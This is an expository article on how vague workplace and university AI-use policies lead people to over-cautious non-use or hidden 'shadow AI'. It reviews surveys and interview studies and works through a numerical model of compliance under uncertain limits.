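# How ambiguous AI use policies cause over-caution and quiet noncompliance in institutions

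## What makes an AI use policy ambiguous

An AI use policy is an institution's written or spoken rules on which AI tools its people may use, for what work and with which data, and what they must report. Employers, universities and public bodies began writing such policies in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and staff adopted the tools faster than managers could settle the wording. Many of these policies are ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable worker cannot tell from them whether a particular use is acceptable. Silence is also a form of ambiguity, because it leaves workers with the same uncertainty.

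An employee at a consultancy might want a chatbot to summarise a forty-page client contract before a meeting. Her firm's whole AI policy is "use AI responsibly". Summarising is routine work and she intends to check the result, but the contract contains prices and names that the client would not want to see elsewhere, and the chatbot runs on another company's servers. She can't tell from the policy which of these points her firm would care about.

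Later sections cover three responses to this uncertainty. Defensive non-use means avoiding AI that the institution allows, for fear of breaking an unclear rule, as when she reads all forty pages herself although her manager would have approved the summary. Shadow AI is AI that people use for work outside the tools and processes their institution has approved, as when she pastes the contract into her personal chatbot account and tells nobody. Compliance theatre is an institution's use of policies, training and sign-offs that show compliance without changing or checking what people do. For example, the firm might have every employee sign the one-line policy each January and file the signatures.

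### Rules and standards

Her firm has given her a standard, which leaves cases to be judged later. Somebody will decide whether her summary was "responsible" after she has written it, and perhaps only if something goes wrong. A rule settles cases in advance, so under "no client names in public chatbots" she would know before opening the contract that she had to remove at least the names.

Rules can be ambiguous too. "Use only approved tools" is a rule, but it doesn't help a worker who cannot find the list. A standard becomes fairly clear once managers have applied it to enough cases and told people what they decided. Even clear rules can block harmless uses and allow risky ones. A ban on client names would stop a worker from pasting in a press release that mentions a client, but it would let her upload a contract with the names blacked out and every price visible.

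GingerMay, a communications agency, required staff to get an executive's permission for each use of generative AI and to use the company's own ChatGPT subscription, according to *Bosses struggle to police workers' use of AI*, a 2024 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Staff didn't have to guess whether a use was allowed, because they got an answer before they started. The agency's chief executive, Victoria Usher, accepted that approving every use might not be sustainable once the tools became an ordinary part of the job.

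### Six places where ambiguity enters

A policy can be unclear about what counts as AI, which tools people may use, for which tasks, with which data, what they must disclose, and what happens if they break the rules. All six questions arise with the client contract.

A rule such as "staff must not use AI on client documents" is ambiguous if it doesn't define AI. When EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (2026), a survey by a US association for technology in higher education, asked staff about "AI tools", the term included both chatbots and ordinary software with some AI features, such as Adobe's Acrobat. Under that definition, the rule covers a PDF reader with an AI summary button, while under a narrower one it covers only chatbots. Employers can also mean different things by the same ban. In the freelance job policies that *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*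 (2026) examines, some employers who wrote "No AI use" meant exactly that, while others still accepted AI for administrative or drafting tasks.

A clause such as "use only approved AI tools" can still be ambiguous, because whether a use is allowed often depends on the account as well as the product. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026 for *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026). It found that organisations most often approve ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and that workers who go outside the rules mostly use the same three tools through unapproved accounts. Tools also change after a policy is written. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), an engineer at a small startup pointed out that a team may write guidelines for one version of a model and then switch to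 the next, and an interviewee who helped write internal AI policies was changing things "almost weekly".

The freelance policies were ambiguous about tasks when they told workers not to use AI for "making final decisions". The employers did not explain which decisions counted, or whether workers could use AI for the many smaller steps that come before a finished piece of work. If the consultant advises her client based on a summary she only skimmed, it is hard to say which step was the final decision. Other employers in the same study asked for "common sense" or "human judgment" without further explanation.

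"Do not enter sensitive information" may be the most familiar clause in AI use policies, but it is ambiguous because almost any business document, such as a client contract, is sensitive to somebody. An institution can make the clause clearer by tying it to labels that its documents already carry. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, lists one such restriction that an employer might impose, under which staff may use the chatbot only on documents up to a given confidentiality level, on a scale from "Public" to "Strictly Confidential". An employee could then check the label on the contract to see whether the rule allows it. Walmart's 2024 policy was less definite than this but more definite than "sensitive". Workers could use outside chatbots as long as they left out private or proprietary information, but they still had to decide what was proprietary.

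Policies can also be ambiguous about disclosure, which means telling a manager, client, teacher or reader that AI was part of the work. "Be transparent about your use of AI" does not make clear whether the consultant must tell her client, her manager, or no one, given that the summary never leaves her desk. Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* were more likely to report voluntarily disclosing AI use when the policy encouraged AI. This suggests that people infer what they must disclose partly from how welcoming the rest of the policy sounds.

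Finally, "misuse may lead to disciplinary action" doesn't specify the penalty, so employees can't judge how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The most common consequences in SHRM's survey were formal warnings, workplace investigations, and corrective measures such as mandatory training and supervision. At Walmart, by contrast, security staff monitored the requests that workers sent to outside chatbots from company devices and contacted them on the spot, under a policy that Jerry Geisler, the chief information security officer, called "non-punitive".

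### Four states that surveys blur

Pollsters who ask about AI rules at work often group together four situations: no policy, a policy workers don't know about, an unclear policy, and a clear policy that nobody enforces.

When an employer has no AI policy, people interpret its absence in opposite ways. Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of US workers who were not self-employed said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbots. In 2024, the Financial Times interviewed Matt, a pseudonymous 27-year-old researcher at a pharmaceutical company, whose boss had neither forbidden nor suggested using ChatGPT. He had it write his code, though he felt embarrassed and was unsure whether he was allowed to. SHRM's analysts made the opposite assumption. They found that 8% of workers use AI for work at organisations that have not implemented it, and inferred that this use is not approved.

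An unknown policy is one that exists but has not reached the worker. The consulting firm Korn Ferry's *Are You Violating AI Policy?* (2025) describes a company whose AI guidelines were on page 87 of its IT-security policy. The company expected nobody to look there, so it emailed a summary to all staff. Hardly anyone read the email, and it confused the few who did, so for them the policy went from unknown to unclear.

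Enforcement is a separate matter again. Of the workers in SHRM's survey who had knowingly broken their organisation's AI rules, 39% had faced no consequences. These people understood the rule well enough to know they were breaking it, so better wording would have done little for them. (Some may simply have escaped notice, which is a different failure from an employer who notices and shrugs.)

A manager needs to know which of the four states she is in to decide whether to write a policy, publicise it, rewrite it, or check on it. Survey figures often don't distinguish between these states. Founder Reports, a small business site, puts at 44% the share of workers whose employer has no clear AI policy or who "aren't sure one exists". That figure could include workplaces where the policy is missing, unpublicised, or unclear.

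### How many workers lack clear rules

The newest large US poll comes from CNBC and the polling company SurveyMonkey, which published it in August 2026. It took place in July and reached 1,686 workers and students, according to Quasa's *Survey* (2026). Among workers, 55% said their employer had no official policy on AI use, 34% said AI was optional, 6% said it was required and 5% said it was prohibited (SurveyMonkey, 2026). The answers add up to 100%, with no share for people who did not know, so the 55% probably includes some workers whose employer has a policy they never heard of. Making AI optional doesn't guarantee clarity either, since the consultant's use of AI is optional and she is still stuck.

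Employers report having AI policies more often than workers do. In a 2026 survey by the law firm Littler Mendelson, 68% of employers had formal AI governance policies (HR Dive, 2026). SHRM (2026) surveyed 1,908 human resources staff in December 2025 and put the share of organisations with a policy on employees' AI use at 49%; only a quarter believed theirs was future-proof. SHRM's survey of workers the following spring gave 47% among organisations that had adopted AI, and 36% among those with fewer than 100 employees. Some of the gap between 68% and the workers' answers must come from who took part and what they counted as a policy. A "governance policy" can regulate which hiring software a company buys without covering how employees use AI in their own work.

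EDUCAUSE went further than most in trying to distinguish institutions that have no AI policy from those whose staff don't know about it. In September and October 2025, its *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey* asked 1,960 people in higher education whether they were "aware of any policies or guidelines" meant "to guide (or prohibit) your work-related use of AI". Only 54% said yes, although 94% had used AI for work in the previous six months. Even among the people best placed to know, 38% of executive leaders and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff were unaware of any policy. EDUCAUSE concluded from this that many institutions have no policy.

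The inference is sound within limits, and it allows a rough estimate. If those two groups always knew of a policy where one existed, then 30 to 38 points of the 46% who were unaware would reflect missing policies, and the other 8 to 16 points would reflect policies that had not reached staff. This assumes that the two groups work at much the same institutions as everyone else, but cybersecurity staff may well be concentrated at larger universities, which are more likely to have a written policy.

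People can know that a policy exists without knowing how to apply it. EDUCAUSE also found that 56% of respondents were confident or very confident, given the policies in place, in "knowing how—and how not—to use AI in your work". Korn Ferry reported in August 2025 that half of US workers called their company's AI policies unclear.

The survey with the most informative answer options is a May 2026 poll of 1,020 employed US adults by Resume Now, a careers site. In it, 5% said that messages about AI had been inconsistent or unclear, and 16% had received little or no guidance. Another 26% had "general guidance, but nothing specific to their role", which describes "use AI responsibly" well. This was the largest group with any guidance, and a question that offered only "clear" and "unclear" would have hidden it. Clear guidelines with specific use cases for their job were available to 21%, or about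 three in ten if we leave out the 28% who said they do not use AI at work. Resume Now sells résumé tools and drew its sample from an online panel, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Gallup, which draws its panel by random sampling, asks a looser question. *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 26% of US employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. This figure does not measure clear rules, because a plan can be clear without covering client contracts. In an earlier round that year, Gallup (2026) found that one in five employees were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI at all, and these people are unlikely to know its policy.

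The large surveys from outside the United States are older. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in the months up to January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, for Euronews). Melbourne Business School's summary, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, reports that 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

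### Eleven teams in one software company

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, November 2026) shows the same gap inside a single firm. Verì interviewed staff from eleven teams at a privately held software company between July and September, while working there. The forms for ten of the teams included the question "Is the participant aware of any policy on AI tool use and data handling?" Of the 65 people who answered it, 41 were not aware of any policy, 18 were aware but unclear on the details, and 6 chose "Yes, and follows it". So 91% knew of no policy or were unclear on what it contained. The form for the eleventh team, which had 33 respondents, did not include the question.

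Verì also asked how often people used AI, on a scale from 0 ("Rarely") to 5 ("Most working days"), and compared the answers.

| Answer on policy | Use score 0–3 | Use score 4–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not aware, or unclear on details | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| "Yes, and follows it" | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 36 | 65 |

The table supports neither the view that unclear rules scare people off using AI nor the view that they leave people free to do as they like. Five of the six people who knew the policy (bottom row) were frequent users, which fits the first view, and 31 of the 36 frequent users had no clear policy to follow, which fits the second. But having only six people in the clear group leaves little to compare against. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.21, so a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five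 if policy awareness and use were unrelated.

A larger sample would not have fixed the other problems. Verì recorded awareness and use at a single moment, so frequent users may have looked for the policy because they used AI so much. Teams also differed in their tasks and perhaps in their access to tools, and either difference could affect use regardless of the policy. The company may have had no policy, in which case the 41 were right. The form also had no option for someone who knew the policy and ignored it, which would be awkward to admit to a colleague anyway. Much larger samples also fail to show which came first, including the Gallup panel in Kemp (2026), *AI in the Workplace*, where frequent use is more common among employees who strongly agree that their organisation's AI policies are clear.

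## How workers interpret unclear AI rules

Staff who know that a policy exists still have to decide what it means for each task. Some of the people Verì interviewed did not know whether their company's policy let them give sensitive work information to an AI tool. Workers in that position have to guess, and they can guess wrong even when they want to comply and their employer wrote the policy in good faith.

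Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, treat this guess as a stage of its own. They interviewed 20 US undergraduates about using AI for essays and read the course policies that 14 of them supplied. In any course, they found, ideas about proper AI use exist in at least five places: the instructor's intention, the written policy, the student's understanding of that policy, the student's own view of what is right, and what the student does. One syllabus allowed AI for idea generation, and a student took that to include copying and pasting the chatbot's text, which the syllabus did not mention. Other students misremembered their policy or confused it with another course's. (Some understood the rule and found reasons to break it, which a later section covers.)

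### One clause, two honest readers

A course policy described in Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026), *Participatory, not Punitive*, let students "use AI lightly". One student reread the policy and still asked how much use counted as light.

Suppose Maya and Tom are taking a course that allows students to use AI "lightly," and both want to obey the rule. Maya asks a chatbot for one paragraph, pastes it into a ten-page essay and writes the rest herself. Tom never pastes any of the chatbot's text, but he consults it at every stage, for an outline, sources, objections to his argument and comments on each draft. If "lightly" refers to how often a student uses the tool, Maya has complied and Tom has not. But Tom has complied if it refers to how much of the essay a machine wrote, and then it is unclear whether Maya has.

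University rules are generally better at handling cases like Maya's. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) applied the same 15 cases of student AI use to the published rules of 20 Australian universities. When a student openly kept one AI-written paragraph, the rules at 2 universities did not support any answer. The same was true at 11 universities when a student openly used AI for an outline, and at 16 when a student openly used AI to find sources and then checked them. When the assignment itself banned AI, the rules supported the same answer at all 20.

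Careful readers of these documents also disagreed with each other. Poudyal sorted the cases into five categories, from "clearly permitted" to "clearly prohibited", with help from an AI agent. A second person, working without AI, then sorted 75 of the 300 case-university combinations and agreed with Poudyal on 43 (57.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.395.

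It is easy to disagree when there are five categories, but a student mostly needs to know whether to go ahead. If "potential breach" and "clearly prohibited" are treated as the same warning, agreement rises to 59 of 75, or 79%. Most of the remaining disagreements were over whether the rules gave conditional permission or no answer. Both readers had a codebook and time to study the documents, which few students or employees are likely to have.

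### Signals beyond the text

When a policy's wording doesn't settle a question, people look for guidance elsewhere. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, the study of freelancers whose job policies appeared in the previous section, draws on interviews with 41 freelancers from five platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, and a later survey of another 100. Clients rarely gave written guidance before a contract began. At most, they conveyed "a general vibe" of whether they liked AI.

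The freelancers therefore took a large volume of work, a short deadline and low pay as tacit permission to use AI. One said that if a client wanted 500 Excel tasks by the following Wednesday, "that's a clear green light for AI". The reasoning is sensible, since nobody could do the job by hand at that speed and price, but the client may have underestimated the work.

Employees can also look to their managers for cues about AI rules. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 US employees. People who received regular feedback that helped them develop were more likely to say that their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Makridis suggests that employees infer the strategy more from day-to-day communication with managers than from formal announcements. This evidence is indirect because the panel didn't record what managers said about AI.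 Employees who like their managers may also rate everything at work more generously.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes a participant to whom colleagues sometimes report. This person had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times and expected to keep doing so as long as the use looked responsible. A colleague who noticed this would learn that AI use was acceptable, but not where this person drew the line.

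### Silence as a yes or a no

Freelancers often took a client's silence as consent. One, who taught as a day job, could tell when students used AI and assumed clients could too, so they took a lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, 63.5% of workers believed that clients could identify AI use most of the time by looking at the work. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability at 3.11 out of 5 on average, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. Many clients probably hadn't noticed the AI, so their silence didn't mean consent.

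Employers' silence is also an unreliable sign of approval. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for shadow AI, but only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy. Workers who take silence for approval therefore risk discipline, even though 62% of the same executives said the risk of shadow AI was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

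*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) tested how people fill such gaps. In the study, 80 adults read about a farm with four barns. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which the rules did not mention. The average rating was 1.93 among people who had read permissions and 5.74 among people who had read prohibitions.

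A list of approved AI tools suggests that all others are off limits, while a list of banned uses suggests that everything else is allowed. Nichols and Gaus (2018) first found this effect in *Unspoken Rules*, and predicted it from the assumption that whoever teaches the rules chooses informative examples. People who read one permission and one prohibition tended to treat unmentioned acts as allowed, though less so if the act could do harm. Many AI use policies contain both kinds of rule, so readers may tend to assume that an unlisted task is allowed, but less so if it involves a client's data.

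Rules about duties leave more doubt. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. Ratings for the green barn averaged 4.02 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.27. A spread that wide is possible only if most people answered near one end or the other, so the group had split between yes and no. Nearly all the freelance clients' policies listed duties, such as checking the output or reporting AI use to a manager. A worker who reads that she must check AI output can't tell from that rule whether she may use AI for the task in front of her.

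These experiments probably overstate how firmly people draw conclusions at work. Participants read that the mice's rulebook had only two rules, so they could treat it as complete, but an employee may suspect that her employer wrote the policy before the tool existed.

An institution can remove the doubt by stating what it means when its rules don't mention AI. In Poudyal's study, the binding rules at Curtin University and RMIT University did not mention generative AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's guidance prohibited its use without written permission, and only one case remained unanswered. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but gave no default for courses that had none, and ten cases remained unanswered.

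### How freelancers read their clients' policies

The freelance researchers then measured how far readers' guesses about a policy were from what its writer meant. They asked 145 clients to copy out their AI policy, or write one if they had none, and to choose which of five levels of AI use it was meant to permit: none, minor parts of the work, key job functions, as much as possible, or full automation. The researchers then recruited 100 new workers, who each read five of these policies, one from each level, and chose a level for each.

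The gap is the number of steps on the scale between the worker's choice and the client's. A positive gap means that the worker read the policy as looser than the client intended. Cohen's d divides the average gap by how much the gaps vary, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average gaps below follow from the study's regression coefficients. The last column shows the gap that would result if workers ignored the policy and picked an option at random, which the subsection after next uses as a comparison.

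| What the client meant | Average gap (steps) | Cohen's d | Gap from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use | +0.31 | 0.38 | +2 |
| AI for minor tasks | +0.77 | 0.74 | +1 |
| AI for major tasks | −0.14 | −0.13 | 0 |
| AI as much as possible | −0.53 | −0.48 | −1 |
| Full automation | −1.40 | −1.36 | −2 |

Workers read restrictive policies as looser than the clients meant and encouraging ones as stricter. The study groups the "major tasks" policy with those that workers read too strictly, but the gap for that policy was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.214). Across all policies, workers erred slightly toward strictness, by 0.17 of a step.

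Workers also said how they would use AI under each policy, and their planned use did not differ significantly from what they thought the policy allowed. If they act as they predicted, those who misread a policy will either break it or avoid uses it allows. They also misjudged what they had to disclose, a problem related to the reasons people hide AI use.

### "Minor" and "major" tasks

Policies that allowed AI for "minor tasks" caused trouble partly because clients and workers disagreed about which tasks were minor. Both groups considered proofreading, summarising and grammar checks minor. Workers also considered drafting emails minor, but clients thought it depended on the recipient and considered a message to a customer major. All clients considered idea generation major, while many workers considered it minor if they used AI only for early brainstorming or a final touch-up.

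When AI was used for data analysis, workers asked whether the data was sensitive, while clients asked whether they had hired the person to do analysis. A data scientist who let AI handle the analysis would be delegating the core of her job. Workers and clients differed in a similar way over research tasks. Clients tended to call the AI use major when the research fed into an important deliverable, such as a client report, and workers tended to call it minor when AI was only giving feedback on their own work.

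In these examples, workers judged whether a task was minor by how AI helped them, while clients judged it by what the result was for. Both are reasonable meanings of "minor", but a freelancer may be unable to apply the client's meaning correctly unless the client tells her who will read the email or how much depends on the report.

### Does the scale create the pattern?

Plain confusion could produce the two-way result, in which workers seem to loosen strict rules and tighten generous ones. "No AI use" is at the bottom of the scale, so a worker who misread that policy could only choose something looser. Full automation is at the top, so a worker who misread it could only choose something stricter. If every worker picked at random, the average choice would be the middle option and the gaps would run from +2 to −2, as in the table's last column. The observed gaps follow the same order, positive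 for the two restrictive levels and negative for the two most permissive ones.

However, random picking does not explain the sizes of the gaps. It would produce the largest gaps at the two ends, but the gap for "no AI use" was less than half the gap for "minor tasks". Workers understood a ban much better than a partial permission. This finding is more reliable than the two-way pattern because a ban left more room for error on the loose side. The large gap for full automation deserves less weight because fewer than 5% of the clients wanted full automation, so the workers were probably all reading the same few policies.

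Workers may also have been guessing sensibly. A freelancer who can't tell what a policy means might assume that the client wants what most clients want. When the five levels are numbered 1 to 5, the clients' own preferences average 2.97, almost exactly the middle, so this assumption would pull every reading towards the middle. That would be a real habit of interpretation, and it would cause mistakes with unusual clients.

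Clients may have caused some of the errors. If a client wrote a cautious paragraph and then ticked "fully automate", someone who read the paragraph accurately would look too strict. This mismatch is more likely among clients who had no policy and wrote one for the survey.

The full spread of answers would help separate these explanations. A worker reading a "minor tasks" policy can err one step stricter, to "no AI use", or one step looser, to "key job functions". Random errors would split about evenly between the two, while a habit of loosening strict rules would produce more "key job functions" answers. Asking the same workers to read the same policies a week later would show how much of the error was random, since random mistakes would not repeat. A second person on the client's side could also classify each policy to check the client's answer.

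A stronger test would replace the scale with a list of concrete tasks, only some of which the client permits, so that workers could be too strict or too loose under every policy. The freelance study came close, but it listed only uses that clients had permitted, so workers could err only by being too strict. Workers and clients still disagreed considerably (d = 0.78), most of all under the "minor tasks" and "major tasks" policies. Under "minor tasks", workers therefore overestimated how much AI the client would accept in general, but also doubted particular uses that the client had approved.

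Workers who had seen explicit AI policies from earlier clients read the new ones more accurately (coefficient 0.51, standard error 0.19), which suggests that practice helps. The paper reports p < 0.001, but its t-value of 2.66 corresponds to a p-value just under 0.01, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. Workers' general beliefs about whether clients allowed AI, or could detect it, made no difference.

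The researchers did not assign freelancers to see policies beforehand, so those who interpreted the policies more accurately may simply have had more freelancing experience. Experience can also mislead workers. Many who lacked clear guidance applied a previous employer's rules, which often didn't match what the new client wanted.

### How students and teachers read university wording

In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 documents on generative AI from 101 US universities and found nine recurring rules. AI agents did most of the labelling, and a researcher who checked 342 of the labels confirmed 331. A rule telling students to check with their instructor appeared at all 101 universities. The typical university had six documents from four offices, so a student might have to combine several to learn what applied to her.

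The researchers then showed the nine rules to 20 students and 20 teachers and asked each to discuss three or four. Students found four of them vague: get your instructor's approval, submit only your own work, do not pass off AI content as your own, and expect academic penalties for unacceptable use. They filled the gaps by distinguishing between copying AI text and using AI as a tool. One student admitted using AI in a course that banned it, but never copied and pasted, and felt that the work "was still all my own". Like some of the freelancers, this student treated a ban as looser than it was.

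Students also drew conclusions from enforcement. One remembered a course that banned AI with no apparent way of checking, and said "there's no consequences, I guess". Another assumed instructors might be running detection software, but didn't know whether any were. A third suspected teachers left the boundaries vague on purpose because they knew students would use AI anyway.

Teachers also applied different standards. Several accepted AI in coursework as long as the student had clearly done the thinking. A reading and writing teacher ruled out AI summaries of assigned texts because summarising was one of the skills the course was meant to teach. A student taking both kinds of course could interpret the same phrase the same way in each and be right in only one.

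The tone of a rule also mattered to students. Rules about dishonesty and penalties made several worry about getting into trouble, while rules that held them responsible for errors in AI output led some to describe checking it as a habit. One student who felt that everyone "preaches constantly not to use AI" also recalled an instructor who encouraged it and asked only for proper citation. The interviews cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the teacher's attitude, because no one tested different versions of a rule in otherwise identical courses. With 20 volunteers on each side, the interviews show some of the ways people interpret these rules but not how common each interpretation is.

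The student who thought the vagueness was deliberate had decided not to ask for clarification, partly to avoid drawing attention to classmates and partly for fear of learning that AI was forbidden while "everyone else is using it". One teacher thought the approval rule was reasonable in theory but impractical in a class of 200, where it would add more messages between students and staff.

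## Why one unclear rule makes some people too cautious and others too bold

Two employees can agree about everything a vague policy might mean and still respond in opposite ways. One reason is that they may have different amounts to lose. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, showed how this happens under laws that use words like "reasonable" or "substantial". One of their examples is a railway that decides how much to spend on stopping sparks from its trains without knowing how much a court will later think it should have spent. An employee has much the same problem when she doesn't know how much AI use her manager will later consider responsible.

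### An uncertain limit

In the simplest version of their model, a person chooses how much of something to do, x, and gains B(x) from it. She pays a penalty K if x is past a line, but she finds out where the line is only after she has chosen. Beforehand she knows only the probability, F(x), that the line is somewhere below x. On average, her payoff is

B(x) − K·F(x)

F(x) is the chance that an employee's AI use breaks the rule. K is her expected penalty for a breach, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment.

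If she knows where the line is, F(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so one small step over it exposes her to the whole penalty. She either stops at the line or, if the penalty is too small to worry her, ignores the line.

An unclear rule spreads the risk of a penalty over many steps instead of placing it at a single point, and this has two opposing effects. Stopping where the line most likely falls is no longer safe, so people may cut back further to reduce their risk. But each extra step adds only a little to the risk they are already running, so they may instead go past the point where a clear line would have stopped them.

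### Two colleagues under one policy

Suppose Nadia and Joel work at the same firm, and x is the number of hours a week they each spend on AI-assisted work. Each gains B(x) = 10x − x²/2 points. The first hour adds 9.5 points and each later hour adds one point less than the hour before, so the tenth adds half a point and an eleventh would subtract half a point. With no policy, both would choose 10 hours and gain 50 points.

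Nadia and Joel would each lose 200 points if caught past the limit. Nadia sits next to their manager and has a 20% chance of being caught, so her K is 40. Joel works from home and has a 7.5% chance, so his K is 15. The table compares a known limit of 5 hours with a limit that could be anywhere from 3 to 7 hours, with every point in that range equally likely.

| Weekly hours | Gain | Nadia, limit known | Nadia, limit 3 to 7 | Joel, limit known | Joel, limit 3 to 7 |
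|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | **25.5** | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 | **37.5** | 17.5 | **37.5** | 30 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 35 | **35** |

When they know the limit, both choose 5 hours. When they don't, Nadia cuts back to 3 hours, the most she can use without risk, and Joel goes up to 10. At 5 hours, Joel would already face an expected penalty of 7.5 points. Going up to 10 hours adds 7.5 points to that penalty but gains him 12.5 points. The average limit is still 5 hours, and neither has misunderstood anything.

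The uncertainty also lowers Nadia's payoff more than Joel's, by 12 points compared with 2.5, so she has a much stronger reason to complain about the policy.

Going from 5 hours to 10 is worth 12.5 points, so people with a K below 12.5 break the limit even when it is clear, and everyone above that obeys it. When the limit is uncertain, people with a K between 12.5 and 24 also go to 10 hours, and everyone above 24 drops to 4 hours or fewer. Nobody chooses 5 hours, or anything else between 4 and 10.

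### How uncertain the limit is

The width of the range matters as much as the size of the penalty. Sam, a third colleague, has a K of 20. He chooses 5 hours if he knows the limit is 5, 4 hours if it could be anywhere from 4 to 6, and 10 hours if it could be anywhere from 3 to 7.

While the range of possible limits is narrow, Sam does best by using AI only as much as he safely can. As the range widens, the safe amount falls and he misses out on more of the gain, until he does better if he stops trying to stay within the limit. With the range centred on 5 hours, this happens when the limit could be about 1.3 hours higher or lower. He would choose 3.7 hours just before that point and 10 hours just after it.

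Nadia sticks to the safe choice longer because she has more to lose, but even she eventually abandons it. If the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 10 hours, the only safe choice is not to use AI at all, and she does better by accepting some risk and using it for 6 hours.

An employer who looked only at average use could miss this. Suppose a firm's many employees have values of K spread evenly from 15 to 40. They use AI for an average of 5 hours when they know the limit, 4.7 when they know only that it lies between 4 and 6, and 5.6 when they know only that it lies between 3 and 7. The last average looks close to what the firm wants, but 36% of the staff are using AI for 10 hours and 64% for 4 or fewer.

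### Penalties that jump and penalties that grow

So far the penalty has been the same for small and large breaches. Calfee and Craswell compared a penalty that jumps at the limit with one that starts at zero there and grows with the size of the breach. The first makes an offender pay for all the harm done, including harm that would have been acceptable from someone within the limit, while the second covers only the harm beyond the limit.

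Suppose each hour of AI use adds 5 points of risk for the firm. The ideal amount is then 5 hours, because a sixth hour would add more risk for the firm than benefit for the employee. The table shows how many hours an employee chooses under different expected penalties.

| Expected penalty for crossing the limit | Limit known to be 5 | Limit 4 to 6 | Limit 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 5 | 4 | 3 |
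| 20 points | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 15 points | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 points for every hour worked with AI | 5 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 points for each hour past the limit | 5 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 points, plus 5 for each hour past the limit | 5 | 4.3 | 5 |

All six penalties work equally well when employees know the limit. When they don't, a penalty that starts at zero and grows no faster than the harm leads only to overuse. Someone slightly over the limit faces almost no penalty, so employees have little reason to keep a safety margin, and they may not have broken the rule anyway. A penalty that jumps at the limit gives them a reason to stay well below it. If the penalty is large enough, they become too cautious, and if it is too small, they stop trying to stay safe, as Joel did.

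In theory, an employer can correct for the uncertainty by adjusting the penalty. An employee who works 5 hours when the limit could be anywhere from 3 to 7 has an even chance of being over it, so doubling the growing penalty from 5 points an hour to 10 leads the employee to choose 5 hours again. This follows the traditional advice to divide a penalty by the chance of receiving it. Calfee and Craswell showed that this doesn't work for penalties that jump at the limit.

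For a flat penalty, their formula divides the harm from one more hour by the extra risk of a penalty that this hour brings. That gives 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 points, which is Sam's K. At 20 points, 5 hours is better for Sam than 4.9 or 5.1, but he chooses 10 hours because that is better still. The formula doesn't account for this because it considers only small changes.

An employer who finds people using too much AI might instead lower the limit without making it any clearer, and this can backfire. An employee with a K of 25 chooses 3.75 hours when the limit could be anywhere from 3 to 7. If the firm lowers that range to 2 to 6, staying safe is no longer worth it to her, and she uses AI for 10 hours. Under a clear limit, lowering it from 5 hours to 4 would have moved her to 4. Calfee and Craswell warned that tightening an uncertain standard could sometimes increase violations.

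### A laboratory test

The model predicts that as a limit becomes less certain, people like Sam will first do too little and then too much. *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested this in a laboratory. Participants chose a level of activity with a slider, and the screen showed the payoff from each position as a number and on a graph. The experimenters set a threshold to represent the legal standard and changed how widely it could vary.

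The results were U-shaped. Participants were too cautious when the threshold varied little, choosing less activity than was best for everyone, but they chose too much when it varied more. The number who chose the compliant level fell gradually as variability rose.

This matches the order of Sam's choices (5, then 4, then 10), but one result fits the model less well. Even the smallest amount of variability made individual choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated people's behaviour. In the model, a little uncertainty should make everyone with the same stakes cut back by the same small amount. People seem to respond less predictably than that, so even a slightly vague policy may produce a wide range of behaviour.

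The experiment is not decisive evidence about offices. Hoeppner (2021), *List of Publications & Research Projects*, still listed it as a working paper five years after it first appeared. The legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov have also pointed out that the slider is so abstract that it could represent uncertainty about the rule, about the facts or about being caught. Participants also saw a graph of their payoffs, which an employee who reads "use AI responsibly" does not get.

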